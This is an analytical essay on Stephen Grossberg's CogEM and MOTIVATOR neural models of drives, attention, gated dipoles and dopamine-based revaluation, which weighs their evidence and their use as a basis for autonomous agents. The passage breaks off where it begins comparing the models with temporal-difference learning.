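# Stephen Grossberg's CogEM and MOTIVATOR models as a basis for autonomous agents

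## Why Grossberg says an autonomous agent needs emotion

Stephen Grossberg is a mathematician and neuroscientist at Boston University who uses differential equations to model how brains learn, recognise, want and act. Grossberg (2021), in *Toward Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, dates the start of this work to 1957, when he was a freshman taking introductory psychology. His papers on reward, drive and attention from 1971 to 1975 laid the foundations of CogEM, the Cognitive-Emotional-Motor model of how the things an animal recognises come to matter to it. MOTIVATOR, published in 2008, extends CogEM with detailed bodily drives and the brain's dopamine system. Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock (2007) had already described it in a technical report, *Dopaminergic and Non-Dopaminergic Value Systems in Conditioning and Outcome-Specific Revaluation*. Grossberg (2025), in *Neural network models of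 autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, presents both models as parts of a "blueprint" for autonomous adaptive intelligence, his term for a system that learns, decides and acts by itself in a changing world. He intends the blueprint for machines as well as brains, and suggests putting the circuits in chips and mobile robots.

Grossberg also claims priority. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award in computing in 2025 for their work on reinforcement learning, the study of how a system learns from reward and punishment. Grossberg objects that their work started in 1981, while his own neural models of the subject appeared between 1971 and 1975. The dates support his claim to have had neural models of reward learning first, but they don't show that he had Barto and Sutton's method first. He seems not to have thought so at the time. In *Processing of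 Expected and Unexpected Events During Conditioning and Attention*, Grossberg (1982) put their 1981 article in a separate stream of theory, parallel to his own.

Grossberg uses "emotion" to cover hunger, thirst, fear and relief. He models each as a population of cells whose activity reflects the current strength of that need or feeling, and calls such a population a drive representation or, in later papers, a value category. He also holds that sustained activity in the loop between an object's representation and a drive representation produces conscious feelings, but his case for giving an agent emotions doesn't depend on that claim.

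### A light, some food and three kinds of memory

In a simple conditioning experiment, a researcher repeatedly flashes a light at a hungry rat and gives it food a few seconds later. The food is the unconditioned stimulus (US) because it makes the rat eat without any training. The light is the conditioned stimulus (CS), a neutral cue that comes to predict the food. After enough pairings, the light alone produces some of the same responses as the food, such as salivation. This is called the conditioned response.

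Grossberg assigns the parts of this process to different brain regions. The temporal cortex recognises the light. The amygdala and hypothalamus register how strong the hunger is. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex respond strongly when an object is both present and wanted. The basal ganglia send out dopamine signals when a reward arrives unexpectedly, and these help new associations form.

His equations give each cell population and connection up to three kinds of memory, whose laws he dates to 1968:

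- Short-term memory is the activity of the cells. It rises when the light comes on, and feedback can hold it up for a while after the light has gone.
- Medium-term memory is the amount of chemical transmitter left at a connection. Use runs it down and it refills slowly, so a signal that stays on gets weaker.
- Long-term memory is the learned weight of the connection, which outlasts both.

The three multiply. A strong weight delivers nothing while the cue's cells are silent, and little when the transmitter has run low.

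Keeping fast activity apart from slow weights may sound like bookkeeping, but Grossberg gets his first hint of a drive representation out of it. He starts from an experiment on rats. One group received 40 shocks after a light and 40 after a tone, always separately. Another group received all that plus 40 more shocks after light and tone together. When the experimenters then played light and tone together while the rats pressed a bar for food, the group with *less* training showed more fear. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, two psychologists, explained this with a learning rule:

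$$\Delta V_A = \alpha(\lambda - V_\Sigma), \qquad V_\Sigma = V_A + V_B$$

Here $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the associative strengths of the light and the tone, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shock, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Training each cue separately raises its associative strength to about $\lambda$. When the cues then appear together, the rat expects $2\lambda$ but gets $\lambda$, so both strengths fall.

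Grossberg objects that the Rescorla-Wagner rule, read literally, stops each cue from reaching $\lambda$, because $V_\Sigma$ includes the absent cue's strength too. He grants that Rescorla and Wagner clearly meant to count only the cues that are present, and he makes this explicit by replacing $V_\Sigma$ with $S_A V_A + S_B V_B$, where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are signals from the cues' momentary activity. This sum can change within a second, so it can't be a lasting associative strength. He instead interprets $\lambda - S_A V_A - S_B V_B$ as activity in a population of cells that all the cues share, and that population is his drive representation.

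Grossberg's addition of a shared population of cells is hard to argue with. His interpretation of that population as emotional is less well supported, because the cells could just as well signal only a prediction of shock, without any need or feeling.

### The argument

The case for giving an agent drives goes roughly like this.

1. **Recognising an object doesn't say what it is worth.** Chang, Grossberg and Cao make the point about their own vision model in *Where's Waldo?* (2014): the category that recognises an object from any angle becomes active whether or not the object has any emotional value at the moment. A model that stops there can tell you that the thing on the table is a sandwich, and that's all.

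2. **Worth depends on present need.** Grossberg describes geologists who walk into a desert to look at mineral deposits. If they arrive very thirsty, their attention may go to the palm trees of an oasis instead. The rocks and trees are the same either way.

3. **Needs compete, and so do objects.** The geologists are thirsty and curious and perhaps also tired, and they can see rocks, trees and a tent. They can walk in one direction. Something has to settle which need gets served and which object gets the attention.

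4. **So the agent must combine desirability with availability before it acts.** Both words come from the title of a 2018 paper that Grossberg announced as *A unified theory of prefrontal cortex and its functions*. Thirst with no water in sight gives the agent nothing to walk towards, and water in sight without thirst gives it no reason to walk. Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, accordingly gives MOTIVATOR the job of focusing attention on valued goals and releasing actions to get them.

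This seems right for any agent whose needs change, and it is close to common sense, but it doesn't require anything like an amygdala. A table with a row for every object and a column for every need would satisfy all four steps. A thirsty agent would look up the value of water under thirst, find a high number, and approach the water. Grossberg's case for a separate drive stage therefore depends on two further arguments, both about learning.

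### Learning when the delay varies

Suppose a designer leaves out the drive stage and runs a connection straight from the light's cells to the cells that command eating. In a standard form of the learning law in Grossberg's networks, the weight $z$ of that connection changes as

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \varepsilon S (x - z)$$

where $S$ is the signal from the light's cells, $x$ is the activity of the eating cells and $\varepsilon$ is a small learning rate. While the light's signal is on, the weight drifts towards whatever the eating cells happen to be doing. If light and food coincide, that's fine. But let the light's cells stay active for ten seconds, with eating only in the last one. The weight then spends nine seconds out of ten drifting towards zero, and over many trials it ends up near a tenth of full strength. Meanwhile the light grows links to whatever else the rat was doing while it waited,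 such as sniffing around the cage.

The designer could add a fixed delay so that the light's signal reaches the eating cells three seconds later. This works as long as the food always comes three seconds after the light.

Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, describes the synchronization problem of classical conditioning. Without special buffers, he writes, associations "could rapidly extinguish" whenever the delay between the conditioned and unconditioned stimulus differs from one trial to the next. Animals cope with such variation. He credits the solution to his 1971 paper and says it prompted his later work on reinforcement and motivation.

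The solution separates holding the light in memory from learning about it. One set of cells keeps the light's signal active. A second set does the learning, and it fires only when it receives both that signal and a burst from a drive representation. No burst comes during the wait, so these cells don't learn to link the light with sniffing. When the food arrives, if the rat is hungry enough, the food fires the hunger cells, which send a burst to all the cue representations at once. This burst lets the food's cells issue the command to eat and the light's cells learn that command. Because the food's arrival triggers the learning, a wait of two seconds works as well as a wait of eight, provided the light's signal stays active that long.

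Grossberg anticipates the question of why the burst should come from hunger, and answers that the minimal network that solves the synchronization problem includes drives. This answer seems inadequate, because a general signal triggered by any important event would synchronize the light and the eating command equally well. The problem therefore gives a good reason to have a broadcast signal, but very little reason to have a separate one for each need.

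### Keeping old associations

The persistence problem gives a better reason. An animal can keep what it has learned about one cue while other cues predict different outcomes. If an experimenter alternates between pairing a light with food and pairing a tone with shock, the rat continues to approach when it sees the light and freeze when it hears the tone.

A direct link with a general alarm would mix up the two responses here. Suppose the light's activity lingers until the tone and the shock arrive. The alarm goes off, the light's cells fire, and the light starts to become linked to freezing. A little later, the tone's activity lingers and the tone starts to become linked to eating. By the learning law above, each weight drifts towards a mixture of the two, and after enough alternation both cues trigger some eating and some freezing.

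Separate drives can solve this problem. In the 1984 network, the hunger and fear populations compete, and each learns to send stronger signals back to the cues that have accompanied it in the past. The cues also compete for a limited amount of short-term activity. When the shock fires the fear cells, their signals strengthen the tone's activity, which suppresses the light's. In the learning law, $S$ for the light then falls towards zero and the light's weights stop changing, so its old association survives the incompatible event.

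How well this works depends on the network's settings. Grossberg notes that if the network allows only one winner, motivation switches sharply from one drive to another, while a less strict threshold lets compatible drives stay active together. He expects the setting to vary between species and individuals. The light is presumably also less protected early in training, before learning has made fear favour the tone.

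### Three claims to keep apart

Grossberg switches freely between claiming that brains work this way, that an autonomous agent needs the functions these circuits perform, and that it needs these particular circuits. Evidence can count against one of these claims without counting against the others.

Anatomy and experiment must settle whether brains work this way, and Grossberg has changed his own view of where the drive representations are. In 1984 he assumed that their final stage was in the hippocampus, a region better known for memory; by 2025 he was placing drive representations in the amygdala and hypothalamus. The evidence on the amygdala is mixed. In *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* (2017), Franklin and Grossberg report that rats whose amygdala was damaged before training learned more slowly, while damage after training had no such effect. Some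 conditioning, with food as well as with unpleasant events, survives amygdala damage. They suggest that several pathways support emotion, and that the hypothalamic drive circuits in MOTIVATOR may work without the amygdala. That may well be true, but it also makes the theory harder to refute with lesion experiments.

Independent work on monkeys complicates this account further. In *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning*, Chau, Sallet and colleagues (2015) cite then-recent studies that challenged the idea that the two regions mediate flexible reward-seeking at all. In their own brain scans, activity in the amygdala and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex was more tightly coupled on trials where the monkeys switched choices after a loss. The coupling also depended on whether the reward information was relevant, and the researchers link it to working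 out which choice led to a reward. So the regions do interact during reward learning, as in CogEM, though possibly for a different purpose.

None of this affects the claim that an autonomous agent needs the *function* of emotion, meaning some way of weighing what it recognises against what it currently needs. That claim depends on the four steps, and step 2 doesn't apply to a chess program, because its goal is the same on every move. The argument applies much better to a robot that has to recharge, avoid damage and finish a job.

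Even animals have this ability only in part, since they sometimes need experience before the value they place on something matches their current need. The essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, on the forum LessWrong, compares two findings in rats. Rats short of salt acted as if they knew salt water would now be satisfying, though they had never tasted it in that state. But thirsty rats acted as if they didn't know sugar water would be satisfying unless they had already drunk it while thirsty.

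The most ambitious claim is that an agent needs *this circuit*, and the derivation doesn't establish it. Grossberg shows that a network of his kind can solve the synchronization and persistence problems. To show that no other kind can, he would have to rule out every other way of timing a learning signal and protecting an old memory, and one working agent built differently would refute the claim. Other researchers have shared much of his diagnosis without adopting his circuit. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) also object that standard dopamine models treat the organism as a passive recipient of rewards and punishments and leave out fundamental features of the emotional nervous system, but they propose their own computational framework.

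## How CogEM joins recognition, need and action

Take a hungry rat that has often seen a light come on before food, and switch the light on again. In CogEM this starts a loop through the temporal cortex, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex:

1. The light activates its object category, the learned representation that recognises it.
2. The object category sends signals along two routes. One goes straight to the light's object-value category, and the other goes to the value category for hunger.
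3. The value category fires, because the rat is hungry and the light has come to predict food. It sends its own signal to the object-value category.
4. The object-value category now has input from both routes and fires strongly.
5. Its feedback makes the object category more active, which strengthens the signals in step 2, and so on round the loop.
6. The object-value category also triggers the learned action, such as going to the food tray.

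In *Where's Waldo?* the action is an eye movement towards a wanted object in a cluttered scene. The object category for Waldo responds to him anywhere in the scene, so it doesn't indicate where he is. The boosted category therefore primes other categories, one for each position, and the one that also gets input from the scene directs the eyes.

### What the loop has to learn

The loop responds to the light this way only after the rat has been trained. Conditioned reinforcer learning has to strengthen the path from the light's object category to the value category, and incentive motivational learning has to strengthen the path from the value category to the object-value category. Motor learning calibrates the movement. *Neural Dynamics of Autistic Repetitive Behaviors and Fragile X Syndrome* (Grossberg and Kishnan, 2018) adds a fourth change, in the direct path from the object category to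 the object-value category, as the memory consolidates.

Both later stages fire strongly only when two different kinds of input arrive together, which Grossberg calls a polyvalent constraint. A value category needs a rewarding or punishing cue and a strong enough drive, while an object-value category needs input about its object and support from a value category.

Before training, the light supplies only one of the object-value category's two inputs. The food supplies the other by firing the hunger cells. When the light and food occur close enough together, all the cells on the light's route are active at once and the weights between them grow. After training, the light can supply both inputs without the food, one directly and one through the value category. But if the rat has just eaten and is no longer hungry, the value category stays quiet and the light does not trigger approach.

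In *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation*, Franklin and Grossberg consider a simpler circuit in which the object category triggers the action itself. The object category would send its command to eat at the same time as its signal to the drive stage, so the animal might start eating before the network had registered whether it was hungry. CogEM's extra stage makes action wait for that information. They note that orbitofrontal cells respond both to a cue's reward associations and to how full the animal is, and that patients with orbitofrontal damage tend to behave inappropriately. This evidence fits CogEM, but it would also fit most theories in which the orbitofrontal cortex helps to control behaviour.

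Grossberg and Kishnan say that incentive motivational learning lets you think of favourite foods when you're hungry. This example doesn't fit easily with the two-input rule, because if a value category needs a cue as well as a drive, hunger alone shouldn't fire it. *Where's Waldo?* partly resolves this by proposing that a value category can prime an object-value category from above, and that a separate "volitional" signal from the basal ganglia turns the priming into full activity. So an agent that looks for food when no food cue is present needs some mechanism beyond the basic loop.

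### Attention and blocking

The competition between cues for limited short-term activity, which protects old associations as described in the previous section, also directs attention. Each object category excites itself and inhibits the others, so when feedback from the orbitofrontal cortex boosts one, the rest lose activity. Motivated attention in CogEM is just this shift of activity toward the cue that matters now.

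Competition of this kind can explain blocking. An experimenter first pairs a light with food until a rat responds to the light, then presents the light and a tone together, again followed by food. The tone now reliably predicts food, but it's redundant, and the rat learns little about it.

In CogEM, only the light already has a strong loop, so its category gets the feedback and suppresses the tone's category. By the learning law in the previous section, a weight changes only while its cue is sending a signal, so the tone's weights hardly change. The Rescorla-Wagner rule instead explains the result by prediction error, which is zero because the light's associative strength has already reached $\lambda$.

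Suppose the outcome then changes, so that the tone is no longer redundant. Rescorla and Wagner's rule handles this easily, since a bigger reward means a bigger $\lambda$. CogEM needs a way to shift attention from the light. In 1984 Grossberg proposed that an unexpected event releases a burst of arousal that temporarily shuts off the most active categories. Weaker categories then take over their share of the activity, so the tone could gain attention.

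The two explanations lead to different predictions about the brain. In *Neural Dynamics of Autistic Behaviors*, Grossberg predicts that blocking will be poor when the amygdala responds weakly, because the light then gets too little feedback to suppress competing stimuli. The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not include this feedback. Testing the prediction would be useful but might not separate the two explanations, because a weak amygdala might also disturb the calculation of prediction errors, on which the Rescorla-Wagner rule relies.

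### The gated dipole

The loop described so far can only turn a motive on. Grossberg's 1984 paper describes someone who has to press a lever when a light goes *off*. If switching off the light only silences the cells that respond to it, no newly active cells can trigger the press. Similarly, when a rat escapes from a shock, something has to become active as the shock stops, or the rat has no positive signal from which to learn what it did right.

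Grossberg's solution is the gated dipole, a pair of opposed channels. Let the ON channel be fear and the OFF channel relief. Both receive a steady arousal input $I$, and the shock adds an input $J$ to the ON channel only. Each channel's signal $S$ passes through a store of chemical transmitter $z$, and the signal that gets through is $Sz$. The two gated signals then compete, and the output is the winner's lead. The store obeys

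$$\frac{dz}{dt} = A(B - z) - CSz$$

The first term refills the store towards its full level $B$ at rate $A$. The second empties it in proportion to the signal passing through, with $C$ setting how fast. If $S$ stays constant, the store settles where the two terms balance:

$$z = \frac{AB}{A + CS}$$

With $A = B = C = 1$, a signal equal to the input, and an arousal of 1 in both channels, both stores settle at 1/2. When the shock adds 1 to the ON channel, which represents fear, its signal jumps to 2 while its store is still at 1/2. The gated signals are then $2 \times 1/2 = 1$ for ON and $1 \times 1/2 = 1/2$ for OFF, so ON leads by 1/2. As the ON store falls to 1/3, its gated signal drops to $2 \times 1/3 = 2/3$. OFF stays at 1/2, so ON's lead shrinks to 1/6.

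When the shock stops, both signals equal 1, but the ON store is still at 1/3 and the OFF store at 1/2, so relief leads by 1/6. This lead eventually shrinks to zero as the ON store refills. If the ON channel stands for hunger and the input is food that suddenly disappears, the same arithmetic gives a burst of frustration. Relief can help the rat learn to repeat an escape, and frustration can help it unlearn an action that no longer brings food.

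The rebound needs no extra mechanism. Grossberg (1998), in *Neural Models of Normal and Abnormal Behavior*, points out that the slow store serves as the memory that sets the rebound's size. He also reports that Abbott and colleagues used the same transmitter law in 1997 to explain their data on synapses in the visual cortex. This is independent evidence for the store, but not for a fear-relief circuit built from it.

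### Surprise and arousal

A sudden rise in arousal can also produce a rebound, even if the shock continues. Starting from the settled state, raise the arousal by $\Delta$ before the stores have time to change. The OFF channel's lead is

$$\frac{1 + \Delta}{2} - \frac{2 + \Delta}{3} = \frac{\Delta - 1}{6}$$

OFF's output therefore exceeds ON's if arousal rises by more than 1. Both channels receive the same extra arousal, but OFF's output rises more because its store is fuller. In Grossberg's theory, unexpected events cause bursts of arousal, so a big enough surprise can overturn the current motive. The reversal is temporary because, if arousal stays high, the stores adjust and ON's output becomes larger again.

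This makes sense when the surprise is the absence of an expected shock, which ought to bring relief, but it makes less sense for surprises in general. Arousal reaches both channels equally, so the dipole responds the same way to a missing shock and a slammed door. By this account, a frightened rat that hears a door slam should briefly feel relieved. The noise might also add directly to the fear input, which would prevent the relief, but then the outcome depends on more than the dipole.

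Another oddity of the simple version is that the arousal needed to reverse the channels is $A/C$, whatever the size of $J$, so a surprise that can reverse mild fear can also reverse terror. In Grossberg's more elaborate dipole, the READ circuit, each channel also excites itself. The circuit can hold a motive steady through small disturbances and switch when a large one comes. It also lets cues learn only from the channel that wins the competition, which keeps background activity from saturating their weights.

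The dipole works well only at moderate arousal. Here is the example again with three different arousal levels and the same input of 1:

| Arousal | ON's lead during the input, once settled | OFF's lead just after the input stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

With too little arousal, the agent reacts strongly to the shock but gets almost no relief when it ends, because arousal drives the OFF channel once the input has gone. With too much arousal, both channels are already so active that one more unit of input makes little difference, and the gated signals are 0.91 and 0.90.

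Grossberg's full dipole uses a nonlinear signal, which adds a threshold. When arousal is low, a weak input may produce no output, while an input that passes the threshold produces an exaggerated response. When arousal is high, the threshold is low but responses above it are weak. He uses this to explain why amphetamine, a stimulant, can make people with attention deficit disorder less excitable: it moves an underaroused circuit towards the middle of its range. He grants that such accounts don't fully explain the disorders. An agent's designer would need to regulate arousal, since the same wiring behaves very differently at different arousal levels.

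### Waiting for a delayed reward

The previous section's solution to the synchronization problem works only if the light's signal lasts until the food arrives. In CogEM alone, the signals from the light to the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex largely decay during a long gap, so little remains to associate with the food when it comes. Researchers study such gaps with trace conditioning, in which the cue ends before the outcome begins.

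Delay also causes a problem after learning. Grossberg describes an animal that presses a lever and usually gets food ten seconds later. It looks into the food tray at once and finds it empty. The problem is to explain why the animal doesn't become frustrated after two seconds and search elsewhere, but does become frustrated if the food still hasn't come after ten seconds, even though the tray looks the same both times.

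Grossberg calls the first case an expected non-occurrence of reward and the second an unexpected one. The START model, short for Spectrally Timed Adaptive Resonance Theory, separates them by adding a timing circuit in the hippocampus to CogEM. It works like this:

1. The cue activates a whole range of hippocampal cells. Some reach their peak soon after the cue and others much later, and the later ones stay active for longer.
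2. When the reward arrives, the cells active around that moment gain weight. Cells active only at other times lose it.
3. On later trials, the circuit adds up the weighted activity of all the cells. The sum starts to rise soon after the cue and peaks at about the time when the reward is due.
4. While the sum is high, it supports the CogEM loop, so the agent keeps attending to its goal. It also inhibits the orienting system, which responds to mismatches between what the agent expects and what it finds.

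In a simulation that Grossberg and Kishnan describe, the cue and the outcome were 400 milliseconds apart. The timed response grew over the first four training trials and peaked at that delay. The breadth of the curve matters as much as its peak. If the outcome came after ten seconds, a narrow spike at that point would time the action well, but the orienting system could still interrupt during the first nine.

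START inhibits the effect of an empty tray on attention and emotion, but the animal can still notice the tray, and if food arrives early, it can see and eat it. Once the expected time has passed, the timed signal fades and the orienting system can respond. It sends out a burst of arousal, which clears the current object from short-term memory and can switch the dipole to frustration. The animal shifts its attention and starts to explore.

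Keeping attention on the goal also creates a risk of acting too soon, because an active object-value category can release its action. In START, a similar circuit in the cerebellum times the movement itself. The basal ganglia also have a timing circuit, which MOTIVATOR uses for dopamine signals.

The evidence for the hippocampal part is fairly good. MacDonald and colleagues, whom both later papers cite, found "time cells" in the hippocampus that fire one after another across a delay, with later cells firing for longer, as Grossberg's model had predicted. Damage to the hippocampus before or soon after training also disrupts trace conditioning. These findings support a timing circuit much more directly than they support its proposed control over frustration and exploration.

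START can bridge only short gaps. Grossberg and Kishnan claim hundreds of milliseconds, "or even seconds", so an agent working towards a reward that comes tomorrow would need another way to remember its goal.

### Whether the loop produces feeling

If activity keeps looping from the object category to the value category to the object-value category for long enough, the three categories keep one another active. Grossberg calls this a cognitive-emotional resonance. His idea that it supports conscious awareness of an event and of how one feels about it is still a hypothesis.

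Grossberg draws a parallel with a similar scheme that the neurologist Antonio Damasio developed from clinical cases. Damasio's "map of object X" corresponds to the object category, and his "map of object X enhanced" to the same category after feedback. Damasio's scheme, like CogEM, is a hypothesis.

The experimental support comes from trace conditioning, in which a gap separates the cue from the outcome. Franklin and Grossberg cite Clark and Squire, who found that amnesic patients with hippocampal damage learned normally when cue and outcome overlapped but failed when there was a gap. In healthy people, awareness of how the two were related helped learning when there was a gap but made no difference when they overlapped. Franklin and Grossberg suggest that the hippocampus sustains the resonance long enough for both awareness and learning. Clark and Squire instead propose that trace conditioning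 requires conscious knowledge of the timing, an explanation that fits the results equally well and doesn't involve resonance.

Grossberg's general prediction is that all conscious states are resonant states. It doesn't follow that all resonant states are conscious, so building the loop into a robot wouldn't be enough to show that the robot feels anything. Grossberg (2019), in *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2*, plans to give a navigating agent resonances of the kind "that in humans support consciousness", and argues that conscious states are closely connected with choosing effective actions. In CogEM's equations, though, feedback and competition already determine that choice, and there is no separate variable for feeling.

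## How MOTIVATOR changes an object's value when needs change

Real appetites are selective, but the loop described so far treats hunger as a single drive, so a rat full of sugar would also lose interest in salt. *Neural Dynamics Underlying Impaired Autonomic and Conditioned Responses* (Grossberg, Bullock and Dranias, 2007) describes the "dessert effect", in which someone who has had enough turkey will still eat ice cream. MOTIVATOR (Matching Objects To Internal VAlues Triggers Option Revaluations) therefore splits hunger into separate drives for sugar, salt, fat and protein. Each drive has a matching taste, which for protein is umami, or savoury.

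### From tastes and drives to a choice

When the rat eats, cells in the lateral hypothalamus multiply the strength of each taste by the current drive for it. A value category in the amygdala then adds up the products. If $x_i$ is the strength of taste $i$ and $m_i$ is the matching drive, the food's value is roughly

$$V = \sum_i x_i m_i$$

This simplified example uses illustrative numbers. Food A has a sweet taste of 1 and an umami taste of 1. Food B has a salty taste of 0.9 and a fatty taste of 0.9. With all four drives at 4, A scores $4 + 4 = 8$ and B scores $3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2$, so the rat prefers A. It then eats until its sugar and protein drives fall to 2.2. A now scores 4.4 and B still scores 7.2, so the rat prefers B, even though no connection has changed in strength.

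The rat needs these scores before it eats, when all it has is a light that predicts food A. MOTIVATOR gets them in four steps:

1. While the rat eats A, the amygdala cells for A learn which taste-drive cells are active. They also learn connections back down to those cells.
2. Pairing the light with A teaches the light's object category to activate the amygdala cells for A.
3. Later, the light alone activates these amygdala cells. They send signals down to the sweet and umami cells in the hypothalamus, in place of the missing tastes.
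4. The hypothalamic cells multiply those signals by the current drives and send the results back up, where the amygdala adds them.

So the light brings back a list of ingredients, and the network works out afresh what they are worth.

The orbitofrontal cortex attaches this value to the light. In the equations of Dranias and colleagues, the excitatory input to a light's object-value category is

$$0.1\,I\,(1 + 160M)$$

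where $I$ is the activity of the light's object category and $M$ is the weighted signal from the amygdala. If $I$ is 1 and $M$ is 0, the input is only 0.1. Raising $M$ to 0.1 makes it 1.7, which is seventeen times as much. If the light is absent, $I$ is 0 and so is the input, however hungry the rat is. This is the two-input rule from the previous section in numbers.

When several cues are present, their object-value categories compete. In the simulated choices, the response is an eye movement to the cue whose accumulating signal first reaches a fixed threshold. A cue for a badly needed food is therefore more likely to be chosen, and the response to it is faster.

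A choice rule like this could make an agent switch back and forth between objects. In the example, A loses its lead once its two drives fall below 3.6. The rat switches to B, a few bites lower the drives for salt and fat, and A is ahead again. Rolls et al. (2025), in *Reward-specific satiety and motivation*, argue that sticking with one reward for a while is a more efficient way to forage, because two rewards may be far apart. MOTIVATOR's gated dipoles give it some persistence, since they feed back on themselves and resist small changes. But the simulated choices are eye movements, which take almost no effort to reverse, so they hardly test whether this persistence is enough.

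### What dopamine does

MOTIVATOR recalculates an object's value when the rat's needs change. If the light stops leading to food instead, the rat's needs are the same but the light's link to the amygdala is out of date. The network then has to learn, and it uses dopamine to do so.

A reward, or a cue that predicts one, excites dopamine cells in the midbrain. Cells in the striatum of the basal ganglia learn to inhibit these dopamine cells just when the reward is due. If food arrives on time, the excitation and inhibition cancel. Unexpected food meets no inhibition, so the dopamine cells fire a burst. When expected food does not arrive, the inhibition acts alone and the dopamine cells' activity dips. These bursts and dips signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

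For the link from the light to the amygdala, MOTIVATOR extends the learning law from the first section with terms for dopamine and decay:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \varepsilon S\left[(a + D_1)(T - W) - (b + D_2)W\right]$$

$S$ and $\varepsilon$ mean the same as before, $W$ is the link's weight, $T$ is the activity of the amygdala cells, and $a$ and $b$ are background rates. A burst $D_1$ speeds the weight's growth towards $T$, while a dip $D_2$ speeds its decay. A large enough dip also triggers a burst of arousal, which makes the dipole rebound and silences the amygdala cells. Because $T$ is then zero, the old association decays even faster.

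Dopamine has no such effect on the connections between the amygdala and the hypothalamus. The rat can therefore unlearn that the light means food A without forgetting what A contains, which seems useful for any agent in a changing world.

The division of labour isn't strict. Hunger raises $T$, so a cue should gain more weight if the rat learns about it while hungry. In the simulations, dopamine bursts also shrink as the rat gets full, so they depend on need as well as surprise.

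### What the simulations showed

Dranias and colleagues first trained the model on the foods themselves, which took 40 to 50 trials. Most of the learning about a cue then took about 20 more. The timed inhibition of dopamine developed more slowly, over a further 20 to 30 trials.

In the reversal test, the model chose between two pictures. Picture 1 earned food for the first 10 trials, and picture 2 earned the same food for the next 20. The model chose the wrong picture on trials 11, 12, 14 and 19, and each error produced a dopamine dip. From trial 20 on, it reliably chose picture 2.

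The model switched faster in an alternation test, in which it had already learned that each picture predicted its own food. Choosing picture 1 was rewarded for 15 trials and choosing picture 2 for the next 15, and the model made one error after the switch. This makes sense because picture 2 already had a strong association, so the model could choose it as soon as picture 1's association had weakened.

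The satiety test matters most for revaluation. MOTIVATOR had learned that picture 1 predicted a food with sugar and protein, and that picture 2 predicted one with sugar and salt. It chose between the pictures on five trials with every drive at 4, then on five more with the sugar and protein drives at 2.2. Its preference reversed even though all the weights stayed fixed.

Dranias and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of which way the model's choice switches. In one passage, the model starts out choosing picture 2 and moves to picture 1. In another, it prefers picture 1's food when the drives are equal and picture 2's food when the sugar and protein drives are lowered. The second account is almost certainly right, because picture 1's food is the one that contains sugar and protein. By the simple sum, its value drops from 8 to 4.4, while the other food's drops only from 8 to 6.2. Grossberg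 and colleagues also state in the companion paper that devaluing the preferred food reverses the choice. The simple sum doesn't explain why the model preferred either food at the start, so that preference must come from some other part of the network.

The accounts also differ on whether the first five trials were rewarded, but this matters much less because a network can't learn from rewards while its weights are fixed.

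The reversal doesn't depend on learning, because it occurs with the weights fixed. The experimenters also set the drives by hand, so this test leaves out most of what happens when an animal gets full, including what it learns while it eats.

Most of the agreement with animal data is qualitative. The model's curves have the right shape, and it learns a first discrimination faster than a reversal, as animals do. Dranias and colleagues set the parameters on the simpler tasks and reused them for the choices between pictures, which makes the fit more impressive than if they had tuned each task separately. They had no recordings of brain cells during the satiety choice, so the simulated activity for that task was a prediction.

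### Removing the amygdala or the orbitofrontal cortex

In the companion paper, Grossberg and colleagues disabled parts of the model and compared the results with those from animals with brain lesions. The table covers lesions made before training. "No data" means they knew of no relevant experiment in 2007. Second-order conditioning means that a new cue gains power from being paired with an already trained cue, without food.

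| Ability | Model without amygdala | Animals without amygdala | Model without orbitofrontal cortex | Animals without orbitofrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat less of a food after filling up on it | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Learn to respond to a food cue | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Raise blood pressure at a food cue | Lost | Lost | Kept | No data |
| Respond less to a cue when its food loses value | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
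| Choose a different cue when one food loses value | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Second-order conditioning | Lost | Lost | Kept | No data |

The cue still works after either lesion because the model has a second route, a habit, that runs straight from the recognised object to the eye movement. Dopamine trains this route, and current needs don't directly affect it. A model with only the habit left keeps choosing the cue for a food it no longer needs until enough new trials have changed the weights.

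Lesioning either the amygdala or the orbitofrontal cortex abolishes revaluation, but for different reasons. An animal without an amygdala can't calculate the current value. If the orbitofrontal cortex is lesioned instead, the amygdala still calculates the value but can't attach it to a particular cue. The animal's choices won't distinguish these two failures, but its blood pressure might, because in the model the amygdala controls blood pressure through the hypothalamus, without going through the orbitofrontal cortex. If an animal without an orbitofrontal cortex still showed a smaller rise in blood pressure at the cue for a food it was sated on, that would be good evidence that the value is calculated outside the orbitofrontal cortex.

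The agreement in the amygdala columns should count for less because the lesioned model includes a compensating change chosen by its designers. Removing the amygdala from the equations nearly silences the orbitofrontal cells, so Grossberg and colleagues also raised the direct input from the object category from 0.1 to 10. They reasonably justify this increase with recordings in which orbitofrontal cells became more responsive to sensory cues and less sensitive to motivation after amygdala damage.

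Some results do not fit the model. In an experiment by Pickens and colleagues, animals that had learned about a cue before losing the amygdala still responded less to it when the food it predicted lost value. The model loses this ability whether the lesion comes before or after learning. Grossberg and colleagues reply that Pickens and colleagues devalued the food by poisoning it, which teaches the animal something new, while satiety only changes a need. They suggest repeating the experiment with satiety, which would be a direct test.

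The model also doesn't fully match a gambling study by Bechara and colleagues. Patients with orbitofrontal damage sweated normally in response to winning money, but they lacked the anticipatory sweating that healthy people showed before a risky choice. Grossberg and colleagues suggest that gamblers use working memory, which MOTIVATOR leaves out, to imagine the consequences of a choice.

### Comparison with temporal-difference learning

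Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the standard way to explain dopamine in terms of reinforcement learning. Steven Byrnes, in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, gives its error signal as

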